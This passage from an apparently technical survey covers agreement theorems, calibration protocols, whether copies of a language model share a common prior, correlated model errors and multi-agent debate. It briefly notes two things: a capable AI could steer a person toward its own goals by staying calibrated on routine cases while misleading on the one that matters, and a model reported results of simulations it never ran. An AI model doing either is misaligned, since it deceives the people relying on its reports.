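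Either of two conditions makes a wrong consensus unlikely in a large group. The first is that there is no limit to how strong a person's evidence can be. A large population will then contain people who would contradict a mistaken Senate, so their agreement is evidence that the Senate is right. Mossel and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong consensus goes to zero in this case as the group grows. The second condition is that information flows both ways, meaning that people keep choosing answers and everyone can see the choices of those who see theirs. The chance of error then also goes to zero, even when everybody's evidence is weak, provided that exact ties between the two answers essentially never occur.

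### Which conditions people can check

The table sets out the guarantees, all of which assume a common prior and correct updating.

| Condition | What people announce | What agreement guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence independent given the answer | Exact probabilities, once each | The pooled posterior |
| Evidence independent given the answer | Anything, until each person has at most ε bits unrevealed | At most $n\varepsilon$ bits unpooled |
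| Rectangle substitutes, two people | Anything, until they ε-agree | Average squared error of at most $10\varepsilon^{1/3}$ |
| Rectangle substitutes, two people | First estimates, rounded to the nearest 10% | Average squared error of at most 0.01 |
| Separable quantity | Exact estimates, or trades at a price | The correct value, whatever the prior |
| No condition on the evidence | A public average, repeatedly | Consensus only |
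| Evidence uncorrelated given the answer | Anything, until probabilities match | The right answer with probability at least $1 - 4D/(n+D)$ |
| Evidence independent given the answer and of unlimited strength | Preferred answers, until these are common knowledge | The right answer, with near certainty in large groups |

Independence given the answer can be tested when people have a long record on similar questions. A hospital can check whether, among patients who turned out to be ill, Ben's test missed the disease more often when Ann's did, and whether, among healthy patients, his test gave more false positives when hers did. Comparing people two at a time is enough to check that their evidence is uncorrelated. Full independence in a large group is much harder to establish, because comparing pairs doesn't reveal a common source like the hidden report.

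Records of real forecasters suggest that their evidence overlaps a great deal. In log-odds, the combined forecast should move away from the prior by the sum of the forecasters' individual movements if their evidence is independent given the answer, and by the average if their evidence is identical. Neyman cites a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues in which using twice the average worked well. For ten forecasters, that is a fifth of the movement that independence would imply.

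Checking rectangle substitutes case by case is feasible only in very small problems. If Ann and Ben each have ten possible observations, there are about a million rectangles, and with a hundred each there are about $10^{60}$. It is more realistic to derive the condition from knowledge of how the evidence arose.

People can check separability without a record of past answers, but they need to know how the answer depends on what each person could have observed. This is easy for a designed puzzle, or for a total such as a company's sales, where each regional manager knows one part. Jurors have neither a list of everything they might have noticed nor a record of similar verdicts that later proved right or wrong, so they can't check any of these conditions. They can still share their reasons as well as their conclusions, which pools evidence of any kind.

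## Agreement between calibrated agents without a common prior

A doctor and a diagnostic model both estimate the chance that a patient is seriously ill. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor will ever meet, but the doctor has noticed how this patient reacts to touch, which isn't in the model's data. To hold a Bayesian dialogue, both would have to start from the same correct probabilities for every combination of symptoms, test results and impressions that either could have observed. Nobody has such a distribution, and even if they had one, the updating would be far too slow, as it is in Aaronson's sampling procedure.

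*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common prior with a record of past cases. Every day, Ann and Ben see a new patient. They take turns announcing probabilities until they are within ε of each other, then learn whether the patient was ill. The patients don't have to come from a fixed distribution, and an adversary could even choose them. Ann and Ben's announcements only have to be right on average, in a sense that anyone with the record can check.

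### Being right on average

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events she gives probability $p$ happen a fraction $p$ of the time. Suppose Ann has tested 200 patients, 80 of whom turned out to be ill.

| Ann's forecast | Patients | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 20% |

Ann is calibrated, but this alone doesn't mean she knows much. She would also have been calibrated if she had said 40% for everybody.

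Ben has run a different test on the same patients. He also says 60% after a positive result and 20% after a negative one, and he is calibrated too. But when we sort the patients by both forecasts, the two forecasts no longer match the actual rate in every group.

| Ann's forecast | Ben's forecast | Patients | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 60% | 20% | 50 | 15 | 30% |
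| 20% | 60% | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| 20% | 20% | 50 | 5 | 10% |

When Ann and Ben both forecast a 60% chance of illness, 90% of the patients are ill. Two calibrated forecasters can therefore agree on a probability that is far from the actual frequency in the cases where they agree.

A forecaster is *cross-calibrated* with respect to another if her forecasts stay correct when one also sorts the cases by the other's forecasts. Neither Ann nor Ben passes this test. *Conversation calibration* applies it to dialogue, by requiring each announcement to be cross-calibrated with respect to the one just before it. In the notation of Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, adapted to a yes-or-no outcome $Y$, the announcement $p_k$ in round $k$ must satisfy

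$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid p_k, p_{k-1}) = p_k.$$

Suppose Ann speaks first, and Ben has learned from the record how to reply.

| Ann says | Ben replies | Patients | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 60% | 30% | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| 20% | 30% | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| 20% | 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |

Ben's replies are now correct in every row. He only has to notice that when Ann says 60% and his own test is positive, nine patients in ten turn out to be ill, and he can do this without knowing what her test measures. Once Ann has heard his reply, her own test adds no information, so she repeats his number and they agree.

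The condition goes back only one announcement, whereas a Bayesian's forecast is right on average given everything anyone has said so far. This makes the condition practical, because there are far fewer pairs of consecutive announcements than possible conversations.

### Why disagreements run out

Take the days on which Ann says $a$ and Ben replies $b$. Ben is conversation-calibrated, so the outcomes $y$ on those days average $b$. It follows that

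$$\text{average of } (a-y)^2 = (a-b)^2 + \text{average of } (b-y)^2.$$

Ben's average squared error is therefore lower than Ann's by exactly the average squared gap between their announcements. Over the 200 patients, Ann's error is 0.20, Ben's is 0.15, and the average squared gap is 0.05. Aaronson's proof uses the same identity but derives it from a common prior rather than from the record.

The rest of the proof is the same too, with δ now standing for the fraction of days on which Ann and Ben still differ by more than ε. The limit is again $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ announcements. Real forecasters are only approximately calibrated. For them, Collina and colleagues prove a limit of

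$$\frac{2}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

announcements, provided there are enough days. To come within 10 percentage points on 90% of days, Ann and Ben need at most 2,000.

Calibrated people must agree even if their priors differ. Suppose Ann gives each patient a 90% chance of being ill, Ben gives each a 10% chance, and neither has any private evidence. They can't settle their difference by talking, but the share of patients who are ill can't be both 90% and 10%, so at least one of them is not calibrated. They can check the record to see whose estimates need to change.

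A Bayesian with a correct prior is conversation-calibrated however the other person behaves, so the theorem also covers the classical case. If two such Bayesians share that prior and the patients are drawn independently from it, each day's conversation has the same distribution. A bound that holds on most days therefore also holds for a single conversation with high probability.

In a group of $n$ people, the limit is $2n/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ announcements. One person must be conversation-calibrated with respect to each of the others separately, and each of them with respect to her. Nobody has to be calibrated given everyone's forecasts at once, which would be impractical because the number of forecast combinations grows exponentially with the size of the group.

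### Announcing only actions

Ann and Ben could recommend treatments instead of announcing probabilities. Each would privately forecast the possible outcomes and name the treatment with the highest expected benefit, with benefit measured from 0 to 1. The calibration condition would then apply to pairs of recommendations. For example, Ben's private forecasts must be right on average over the days when Ann recommends surgery and he replies with medication.

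If Ben thinks on each of those days that medication is better by more than ε, then it really is better by more than ε on average. A disagreement therefore raises the average benefit by ε, whereas a disagreement about probabilities lowers squared error by only ε². With enough days, the number of rounds is at most

$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon} + 1,$$

or 101 in place of 2,000 when ε and δ are both 0.1. (Collina and colleagues define agreement as each person finding the other's recommendation nearly as good as their own, but the proof uses only the latest speaker's view.) The limit doesn't depend on how many outcomes are possible. If people instead announced a probability for each of $d$ outcomes, the limit would be $d$ times as high as for a single probability.

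Agents who agree faster can end up sharing less information. In an example adapted from Shi and colleagues, the probability of an event depends on three fair coins. Ann sees the first and third, and Ben sees the second. The probability starts at 50%. It rises by 20 percentage points if the first coin is heads and falls by 20 if it is tails. It then rises by 15 points if the first two coins match and falls by 15 if they don't. It also rises by 10 points if the number of tails is even and falls by 10 if it is odd.

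Suppose the coins land heads, tails, heads. If Ann and Ben announce probabilities, she says 70%, he says 55%, and she then says 45%, which is the pooled posterior. If they say only whether the event is more likely than not, Ann says yes and so does Ben. He would have said yes whichever way his coin had landed, so she learns nothing from his answer and they stop. Across all the ways the coins can land, they settle on the less likely answer a quarter of the time.

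### What each person has to do

Collina and colleagues give a procedure that makes any existing forecaster conversation-calibrated. Ann first announces her original model's forecast. For later rounds, she keeps a separate record for each round and each narrow range that Ben's latest forecast might fall in, such as all the times he said between 60% and 65% in round 2. Whenever the same round and range come up again, she chooses a number that keeps that record calibrated. Simple algorithms can do this for any sequence of outcomes.

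The procedure measures miscalibration by how far the forecasts would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. Suppose half the patients are ill, and Ann says 50.1% for the ill ones and 49.9% for the healthy ones. By the usual measure she is badly miscalibrated, since everyone she gave 50.1% is ill. But moving each forecast by a tenth of a percentage point, to 50%, would make her perfectly calibrated. By this more lenient measure, one simple algorithm stays within about two percentage points of perfect calibration on average over 10,000 days.

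However, Ann needs enough days for each of her many records. The total is on the order of $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$. For agreement within 10 points on 90% of days, that is a billion days, ignoring the constants in the proof, and more patients than any doctor will see. This is a worst-case bound, so forecasters may need far fewer days in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

The procedure also shows that agents can agree without using all their evidence. After the first round, Ann relies only on Ben's last number and her records, and ignores her own test. Ben could similarly ignore his test and repeat Ann's 60% or 20%. He would be perfectly conversation-calibrated because her forecasts are calibrated, and they would agree immediately.

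### Making agreement use both people's evidence

*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adds a requirement, called *no conversation swap regret*, that rules out copying. On the days when Ann says $a$ and Ben replies $b$, Ben must do at least as well as he could have done with any rule, from some chosen set, that uses only his own evidence. If he copies Ann's 60%, he fails, because he could have done better by saying 90% after a positive test and 30% after a negative one.

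When people who meet this requirement agree, neither can improve the shared forecast by using their own evidence. Somebody who had both people's evidence might still improve it, as with the two fair coins whose tosses might differ. A second condition, *weak learning*, excludes such cases. It concerns a class of joint rules, which use both people's evidence. If any joint rule in the class predicts better than the best constant forecast, some rule that uses only Ann's evidence or only Ben's must also predict at least slightly better than that constant.

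On the days when Ann and Ben agree on 30%, neither alone can beat a constant forecast of 30%, so by weak learning no joint rule in the class can beat it either. The same holds for every other number they agree on. So their consensus is at least as accurate as the best joint rule in the class, up to small errors.

Collina and colleagues prove that weak learning holds for joint rules that add a bounded function of Ann's evidence to a bounded function of Ben's. These include linear rules, such as a risk score that adds up points for symptoms. If the sum of two terms is correlated with the outcome, at least one of the terms must be too, so Ann or Ben can predict better by using their own evidence. If the joint rule lowers squared error by γ, one person alone may lower it by only about γ².

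People may have to speak more than once to get this far. Suppose Ben reads a faulty thermometer whose errors vary as much as the temperature does. Ann knows how far off it is but hasn't seen the reading. She can't infer anything about the temperature from the error alone, so her first estimate is the average for the time of year. Ben's best estimate is halfway between that average and his reading. An outsider who heard only these two estimates couldn't work out the temperature. But Ann can recover Ben's reading from his estimate, correct it, and announce the exact temperature in the third round.

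The guarantee is weaker than reaching the pooled posterior because it compares the consensus only with rules in the class. For the two fair coins, no sum of a function of Ann's coin and a function of Ben's predicts better than a constant 1/2. Their consensus of 1/2 therefore meets the guarantee, even though their two coins together determine the answer. The comparison is more useful for the 200 patients, where the best sum would give the four groups 80%, 40%, 40% and 0%, with an average squared error of 0.16. Ann and Ben reach the pooled posterior, which has an error of 0.15, while Ann's test alone has an error of 0.20.

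The result also applies to Bayesians who discuss a single case. For any common prior, their expected squared error after $K$ rounds exceeds that of the best bounded linear rule by at most order $K^{-1/6}$. Halving this bound takes 64 times as many rounds. The rectangle substitutes condition, by contrast, restricts the evidence itself but then guarantees the pooled posterior.

### Passing a prediction down a line

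*Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025) studies people in a line who each speak only once. Each person sees some of the relevant facts and the prediction of the person before her. She uses both to fit a linear regression to past cases, then passes on only her own prediction.

A line of two people can fail. For example, if Ann passes her estimate of the temperature to Ben, he learns nothing from it, and his squared error is half what it would be if he always guessed the average. But if Ben passes his estimate to a third person who also knows how far off the thermometer is, she can work out the exact temperature.

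In general, if any $M$ consecutive people together see all the facts, then after $D$ people the squared error exceeds that of the best linear rule by at most the order of $M/\sqrt{D}$. The proof again uses the fact that squared error cannot fall below zero. Regression leaves errors that are uncorrelated with all its inputs, including the previous prediction. At each step, squared error therefore falls by exactly the average squared change in the prediction, so a long line must contain a stretch where predictions barely change. Everyone in that stretch makes nearly the same errors, so these errors are almost uncorrelated with all the facts that anyone there can see, and no linear rule can do much better.

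The length of the line matters more than the number of people. If everybody reports to one central person, her error can stay large even though they see all the facts between them. On two real datasets, Kearns and colleagues found that predictions quickly approached the best linear rule as the line got longer.

*Networked Information Aggregation for Binary Classification* (2026) extends the model to yes-or-no outcomes, with people passing on log-odds. According to *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (2026), later work has found the best possible worst-case rate. The excess error may not shrink until the line has about $M^2$ people, and after that it falls in proportion to $M^2/D$. If ten people take turns seeing one fact each, getting the excess error down to 0.01 takes about 10,000 people, ignoring constants, compared with a million under the original bound.

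### The price of doing without a prior

These results replace the common prior, which nobody can verify, with conditions that people can check and efficient algorithms can meet. The main drawback is that people need many similar cases with known outcomes, which a weather service has but a jury doesn't. Collina and colleagues show that if cases come from a fixed distribution, people can learn from old cases and then discuss new ones without waiting for outcomes. People must then trust that the new cases resemble the old ones.

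The guarantees also hold only on average. Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 30% for a group of patients, half of them children. If 60% of the adults and none of the children are ill, the forecast is calibrated but wrong for everyone in the group. The stronger requirement in *Collaborative Prediction* would rule this out only if Ann or Ben knew the patients' ages and the chosen rules could use them. If Ann and Ben agree on 90% of days, the other 10% may also include the hardest and most important cases.

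Both people must also be honest. Collina and colleagues warn that a capable AI system might use such a conversation to steer a person towards its own objectives. A dishonest forecaster could stay calibrated on thousands of routine cases and mislead her partner on the one case that mattered to her, with almost no effect on the averages.

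## Whether copies of one model share a common prior

People may not have a common prior, but copies of one language model look like a promising exception. They run on the same weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how a model responds to text. To apply the agreement theorems to them, one can make three identifications:

1. The weights are the common prior.
2. Each copy's prompt, documents and tool results are its private information.
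3. The probability a copy states is its posterior.

Two copies with identical weights respond alike to the same input, apart from random sampling. But the theorem is about people who have received different information, and it requires all their responses to follow from a single prior distribution by Bayes' rule.

Copies of one model can easily fail to share a common prior. Suppose the model gives a delivery a 40% chance of being late, but says 60% if it is told that the driver took the motorway, and also 60% if it is told that he took the back roads, the only other route. One copy, Ann, learns the route and another, Ben, doesn't. Ann says 60% either way, so Ben learns nothing from her answer and stays at 40%. Both numbers can be common knowledge, so the copies can agree to disagree despite having the same weights. Their answers fit no common prior, because the overall chance of a late delivery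 must be an average of the chances on the two routes.

### Do separate runs fit one prior?

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models for this inconsistency. Each question came with a short set of records, such as a news source's past reports. In separate calls, Potash asked for the probability of an event, the probability of each possible hidden cause, and the probability of the event given each cause. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer differed from the weighted average of the conditional answers by less than two percentage points on average. Copies of either model could therefore agree to disagree on such questions, but usually only slightly.

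Other models did worse, especially when the prompt described the evidence in words and the event required several linked claims to be true. On those questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 were off by 0.64 and 0.80 in log-odds, which is 15 to 20 percentage points for a probability near 50%.

Potash's prompts supplied most of the relevant facts. Answers to questions about the wider world depend more on what the weights contain, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found much more incoherence in them. The study asked three models about future political, economic and social events and checked whether their answers followed basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to one. When each question had its own chat, the models broke most of the rules in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions shared a chat,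 Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one out of 30.

A model that can see its earlier answers can make its later ones consistent with them. Debating copies give their first answers in separate chats, where they cannot do this, so the worse result applies to them. The weights behave like a common prior on some well-specified problems, but not on every question.

### Do copies update correctly?

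Filbry and colleagues also tested how models update their beliefs about invented proteins. The prompt stated a prior over eight classes of protein and the probability of each measurement. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' posteriors were far from correct after a few experiments. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched an ideal Bayesian. When the calculation had no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported the output of simulations it had never run. Once it could run code, it came close to the correct posterior. The prompt supplied the prior in these tests, so two different models could have shared it as easily as two copies.

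Updating from the weights alone is harder. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) compared how much models updated on evidence with how much their own probabilities implied they should. Larger models followed Bayes' rule more closely, but every model updated too little. The largest Qwen 2.5 model tested moved its log-odds about half as far as it should have, so evidence that should raise a probability from 50% to 94% would raise it only to 80%. The models had up to 14 billion parameters and were trained only to predict text, so this figure probably understates what current models can do.

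Training can also improve updating directly. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied a small model that recommends flights to a user with unknown preferences. After training on an ideal Bayesian's recommendations, the model made the same choice as the Bayesian 84% of the time. Training on the user's actual choices instead led to 69% agreement, and the original model's agreement was close to the one third expected from guessing.

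A Bayesian also shouldn't be able to predict which way her opinion will change, because she should already have taken into account anything she could predict. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models reasoning about forecasts, contested opinions and reviews of scientific papers. In 51 of 54 conditions, a model that started with a higher probability also tended to revise it upwards more. On contested opinions, a model that started 40 points higher tended to move about four points further up with each step of reasoning. The models received no new evidence between steps, so they were becoming more confident in what they already thought. The study used older models such as GPT-4o, and another model judged how confident each step sounded.

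### What a copy's answer reveals

Running many copies and counting their answers doesn't work as a substitute for asking one copy for its probability. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls, although it could describe the distribution correctly in a single call. Sampled answers can also favour the wrong outcome. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told a small Qwen model that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave "heads" a 68% chance as its next word. Training reduced this to 4%.

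When the task is to give the best answer, it is rational to give the most likely one every time. Ten copies of a model can therefore all give the same answer even if the model assigns it a probability of only 70%.

Stated probabilities are a better choice, though they may omit some information. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate chat, for a decision about the same patient. The decisions contained information about the diagnosis that was missing from the stated probabilities, though little was missing for the strongest models.

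Stated confidence can also be badly calibrated. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judged whether a text supported a claim. When they were at least 90% confident, they were right only about 58% of the time. A listener who trusted such numbers would revise their own estimate far too much.

### Personas and instructions

Engineers often give copies different roles to make them disagree. Ji's three copies were a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert. A role contains no evidence about whether the text supports the claim, so a Bayesian would ignore it. If a copy's probability changes anyway, the role has in effect given it a different prior. *TRACE* likewise treats a role as a way to make the model draw on a different distribution.

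Hanson's argument about the origins of priors applies well here. If an engineer assigned the roles by tossing a coin, a copy that knew this would have no reason to trust the skeptic's prior over the advocate's. The copies could then discount their roles, but that would defeat the purpose of assigning them.

A role can also change how a copy acts on a probability without changing the probability itself. Ji rewrote the prompts to improve the panel's accuracy, and the most successful version corrected seven of 120 answers, all in cases where the panel had previously declined to give a verdict. The new prompt made the panel more likely to give one. Columbo and Maigret similarly follow a rule that makes an arrest depend on whether a detective has cleared anybody.

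Instructions have an even stronger effect on whether copies say they agree. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models discuss opinion questions. Some groups were copies of one model and others mixed different models. With friendly instructions, between 71% and 96% of replies expressed strong agreement, depending on the group. With hostile instructions, the range was 10% to 19%. Yet a model's final choice matched its first over 90% of the time. Stated agreement is therefore a poor substitute for a posterior, and comparing the copies' answers is a better way to tell whether they have reached consensus.

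### When all copies see the same input

Ideal Bayesians with the same prior and the same information agree before anyone speaks, so they have nothing to pool. If copies of one model disagree about the same input, either random sampling has led them to different answers or at least one of them hasn't finished the calculation correctly. In Du and colleagues' treasure chest problem, the copy that first counted 225 gems had the same information as the others but made a mistake.

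Their disagreement is still useful, because it shows that the model's answer depends partly on chance. But exchanging opinions can at best average out that chance. Suppose every copy's estimate contains the same error $b$, plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ that is independent from copy to copy. The average of $n$ estimates then has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

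More copies reduce the second term and leave the first unchanged.

Potash similarly separated inconsistency that changes with a question's wording from inconsistency that doesn't, by asking some questions in three wordings. On a single wording, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were about equally inconsistent, with typical gaps of 0.54 and 0.57 in log-odds between the direct answer and the one computed from its parts. But most of GLM's inconsistency changed with the wording, while a larger share of Gemini's stayed the same. Potash estimates that averaging over ten wordings would reduce GLM's typical gap to 0.20 but Gemini's only to 0.32, and that Gemini's would not fall below 0.28 however many wordings were used.

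### When their inputs differ

Copies that have read different documents or run different tests can learn from each other. Suppose each copy starts with even odds that a patient is ill and puts the chance at 80% after reading one test result. If all the copies read the same result, they should stay at 80%, however many there are. If two copies read results of independent tests, each result multiplies the odds by four, so they should move to 16 to 1, or about 94%. Ten copies with independent results should reach odds of about a million to one.

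The announcements are identical in both cases. As with Ann and Ben's overlapping coin tosses, a copy can't tell from the other's number alone how far to revise its own. It also needs to know where that number came from.

Copies have an advantage over people in that a copy can find out how another copy would respond to a document by reading the document and responding itself. This helps it work out what the other must have seen, but only if it knows that the other is a copy and what inputs the other might have received. A prompt that introduces a message as coming from "another agent" provides neither fact. A copy that reads it may mistake the message for an independent expert's opinion and become more confident after hearing its own opinion repeated.

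Giving two copies of a model different documents doesn't guarantee that their evidence is independent. If the weights make the model overestimate the reliability of official-looking websites, two copies that read different unreliable sites of this kind will make the same mistake.

### Errors in the shared prior

Suppose 10% of patients like this one are ill, but the model's weights imply 50%. Two copies receive positive results from independent tests and share them fully. Together, the results multiply the odds of illness by 16, so the copies move from even odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. Starting from the correct odds of 1 to 9, they would have reached 16 to 9, or 64%. The copies updated correctly and agree, but their estimate is 30 percentage points too high because their shared prior was wrong.

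The copies can't correct the error by talking more, because nothing they could tell each other is relevant to it. More evidence would make the error matter less, though their odds would still be nine times too high.

If two models started with different priors, say 50% and 10%, they would end at 94% and 64% after sharing all their evidence, and an onlooker would know that at least one of them was wrong. Two copies end at the same number, so the onlooker would get no such warning if they were wrong. Finding the error takes outside information, such as a record of how many similar patients turned out to be ill.

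### How many votes copies count for

Shared errors also limit the value of a majority vote. Suppose each of $n$ voters is right with probability $p$, and the correlation between any two voters' errors is $\rho$. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the variance of the share of voters who are right:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big).$$

For independent voters, it would be $p(1-p)$ divided by their number. The correlated votes therefore vary as much as

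$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten copies with an error correlation of 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6 votes. No number of copies can count for more than $1/\rho$, which is about 1.7 here.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses this number to approximate how often a majority is right. Under this approximation, if each of the ten copies is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 71% of the time, compared with 92% for ten independent voters. In the model used by *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), each voter has a hidden score, partly shared with all the others, and answers wrongly when that score is too low. If each voter is right 70% of the time and the scores have a correlation of 0.6, the majority is wrong at least 25% of the time, however many vote.

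Different models make many of the same errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, those from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when from different companies.

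Newer work has measured error correlations for models that judge which of two responses is better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open-weight models, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges from seven model families is equivalent to two. The first four rows below show Hossain and colleagues' results on one set of 400 comparisons. The last row shows Ji's three personas across six datasets, and its number of votes was calculated from the reported correlations.

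| Judges | Number | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier models and five open-weight ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Personas of GPT-5.5 Chat | 3 | 0.54 to 0.91 | 1.1 to 1.4 |

The three personas together count for little more than one independent vote. Reading each other's arguments may also have made their errors more alike. But frontier models from three companies were hardly more independent, so replacing copies with different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

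Some of the correlation among the best models' errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, very accurate models will all appear to err on those questions. If the models also made real errors on another 5%, independently of each other, their measured error correlation would still be about 0.36. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong reference answers hardly affected the result for the ten small judges, but those judges make many more real errors than the best models do.

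The effective number of votes also doesn't show which panel is most accurate. The majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, while that of the mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, even though the larger panel was worth more than twice as many effective votes. A smaller panel can be more accurate if its judges rarely err, even when their errors are less independent.

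### Arguments that a copy can check

The discussion so far treats each message as an opinion, but copies also exchange reasons. Suppose several copies consider whether 8,051 is prime, and one of them writes that 83 × 97 = 8,051. A copy that had said "prime" can do the multiplication and change its mind, without trusting the other copy or knowing anything about how it reasons. If the other copy had only said "not prime", it would have given the first much less reason to change its mind, because both have the same weights and were asked the same question.

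The agreement theorems leave out the search for an answer, because an ideal Bayesian already knows the factors of every number. Real models have to search for them, and random sampling can lead copies to search in different places. One copy's reasoning can therefore turn up information the others lack, even though all the prompts are the same. If each of ten copies has an independent 20% chance of finding the factors, at least one will find them 89% of the time. A majority vote would probably miss the answer, because on average eight of the ten find nothing. This is a strong reason to let copies read each other's work. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes a similar case for examining reasoning when errors are correlated.

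It is less clear how often a group contains a good argument that the vote ignores. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of those right answers may have been guesses, which give the other models no argument to check. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right about 99% of the time.

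Copies may also have few new arguments to offer. Ji compared what the personas wrote in the second round with everything written in the first and typically found very little new. Ji concludes that discussion mostly changed how readily the panel accepted a claim.

Checking can fail for the same reason as voting, since a misconception that leads one copy to a bad argument can lead another to approve it. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the method overrated models less accurate than the grader, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. A calculator or a program that verifies proofs doesn't have this problem. No such program exists for most legal or medical arguments, and a copy's approval of those is much weaker evidence than a program's verification would be.

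### Debate before a judge

Researchers also use "debate" for a procedure in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Qian explains that it is meant for judges who may be unable to work out or verify the answer alone. The debaters try to persuade the judge and may have to defend an answer they consider unlikely. Their statements therefore don't report their posteriors, so the agreement theorems don't apply.

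Copies of a model can be useful as debate opponents because one may expose a flaw in the other's argument, but a flaw that neither can recognise will stay hidden. He and colleagues included debates between two copies of a model in their tests. The direction in which opinions moved was reliably predictable in 11 of 18 conditions on reviews of scientific papers, but not on forecasting questions.

The judge can learn facts as well as arguments from the debaters. Qian cites a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues in which debate beat direct question answering when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. On tasks where the debaters had no such advantage, the results were mixed.

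## Debate experiments in which every model sees the same evidence

When copies of one model all read the same question, they can gain from debate only if one finds an argument or a mistake that another missed. In 2023, Du and colleagues reported that debate among copies of ChatGPT improved results on tasks such as arithmetic, chess and biographies. On 100 school maths problems, a single copy got 77% right and the debating copies got 85% right.

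However, a majority vote among copies that never read each other's answers was right 81% of the time, so half of the improvement was possible without conversation. The other half could easily have been chance, since a score on 100 problems has a standard error of nearly four points. Later studies have therefore compared debate with voting and with asking each copy to think again on its own.

### Debate against voting

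In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave five copies of a small model questions from seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The copies debated for two, three or five rounds. In one arrangement every copy read all the others' answers, in another each read only some of them, and in a third a central copy collected the answers and wrote the update. The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven benchmarks. For debate, it shows the best of the nine versions for each model.

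| Model | One copy | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Debate lost to the vote even though choosing its best version after seeing the results gave it an advantage. For Qwen, the whole difference came from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. For Llama, the vote led by about two points even without arithmetic.

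Longer debates did not help. When all the Qwen copies read each other's answers, their average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. Results were similar for a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on school maths problems, where one copy scored 76%, the best debate 94.0% and the vote 94.3%. When the copies played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84% on medical questions and voting scored 82%. On maths problems, copies with roles did worse when they debated than when they voted.

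### A model in which average belief does not drift

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues model each copy as what amounts to an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. A copy answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. It then adds one ball for every answer it reads, in the matching colour, and counts its own answer too. If $p_t$ is the share of balls in a copy's urn that have the colour of the correct answer after round $t$, they prove that

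$$\mathbb{E}[p_t \mid \text{everything up to round } t-1] = p_{t-1}.$$

The result holds if each copy's share equals the average share among the copies it listens to, as it does when identical copies all hear each other.

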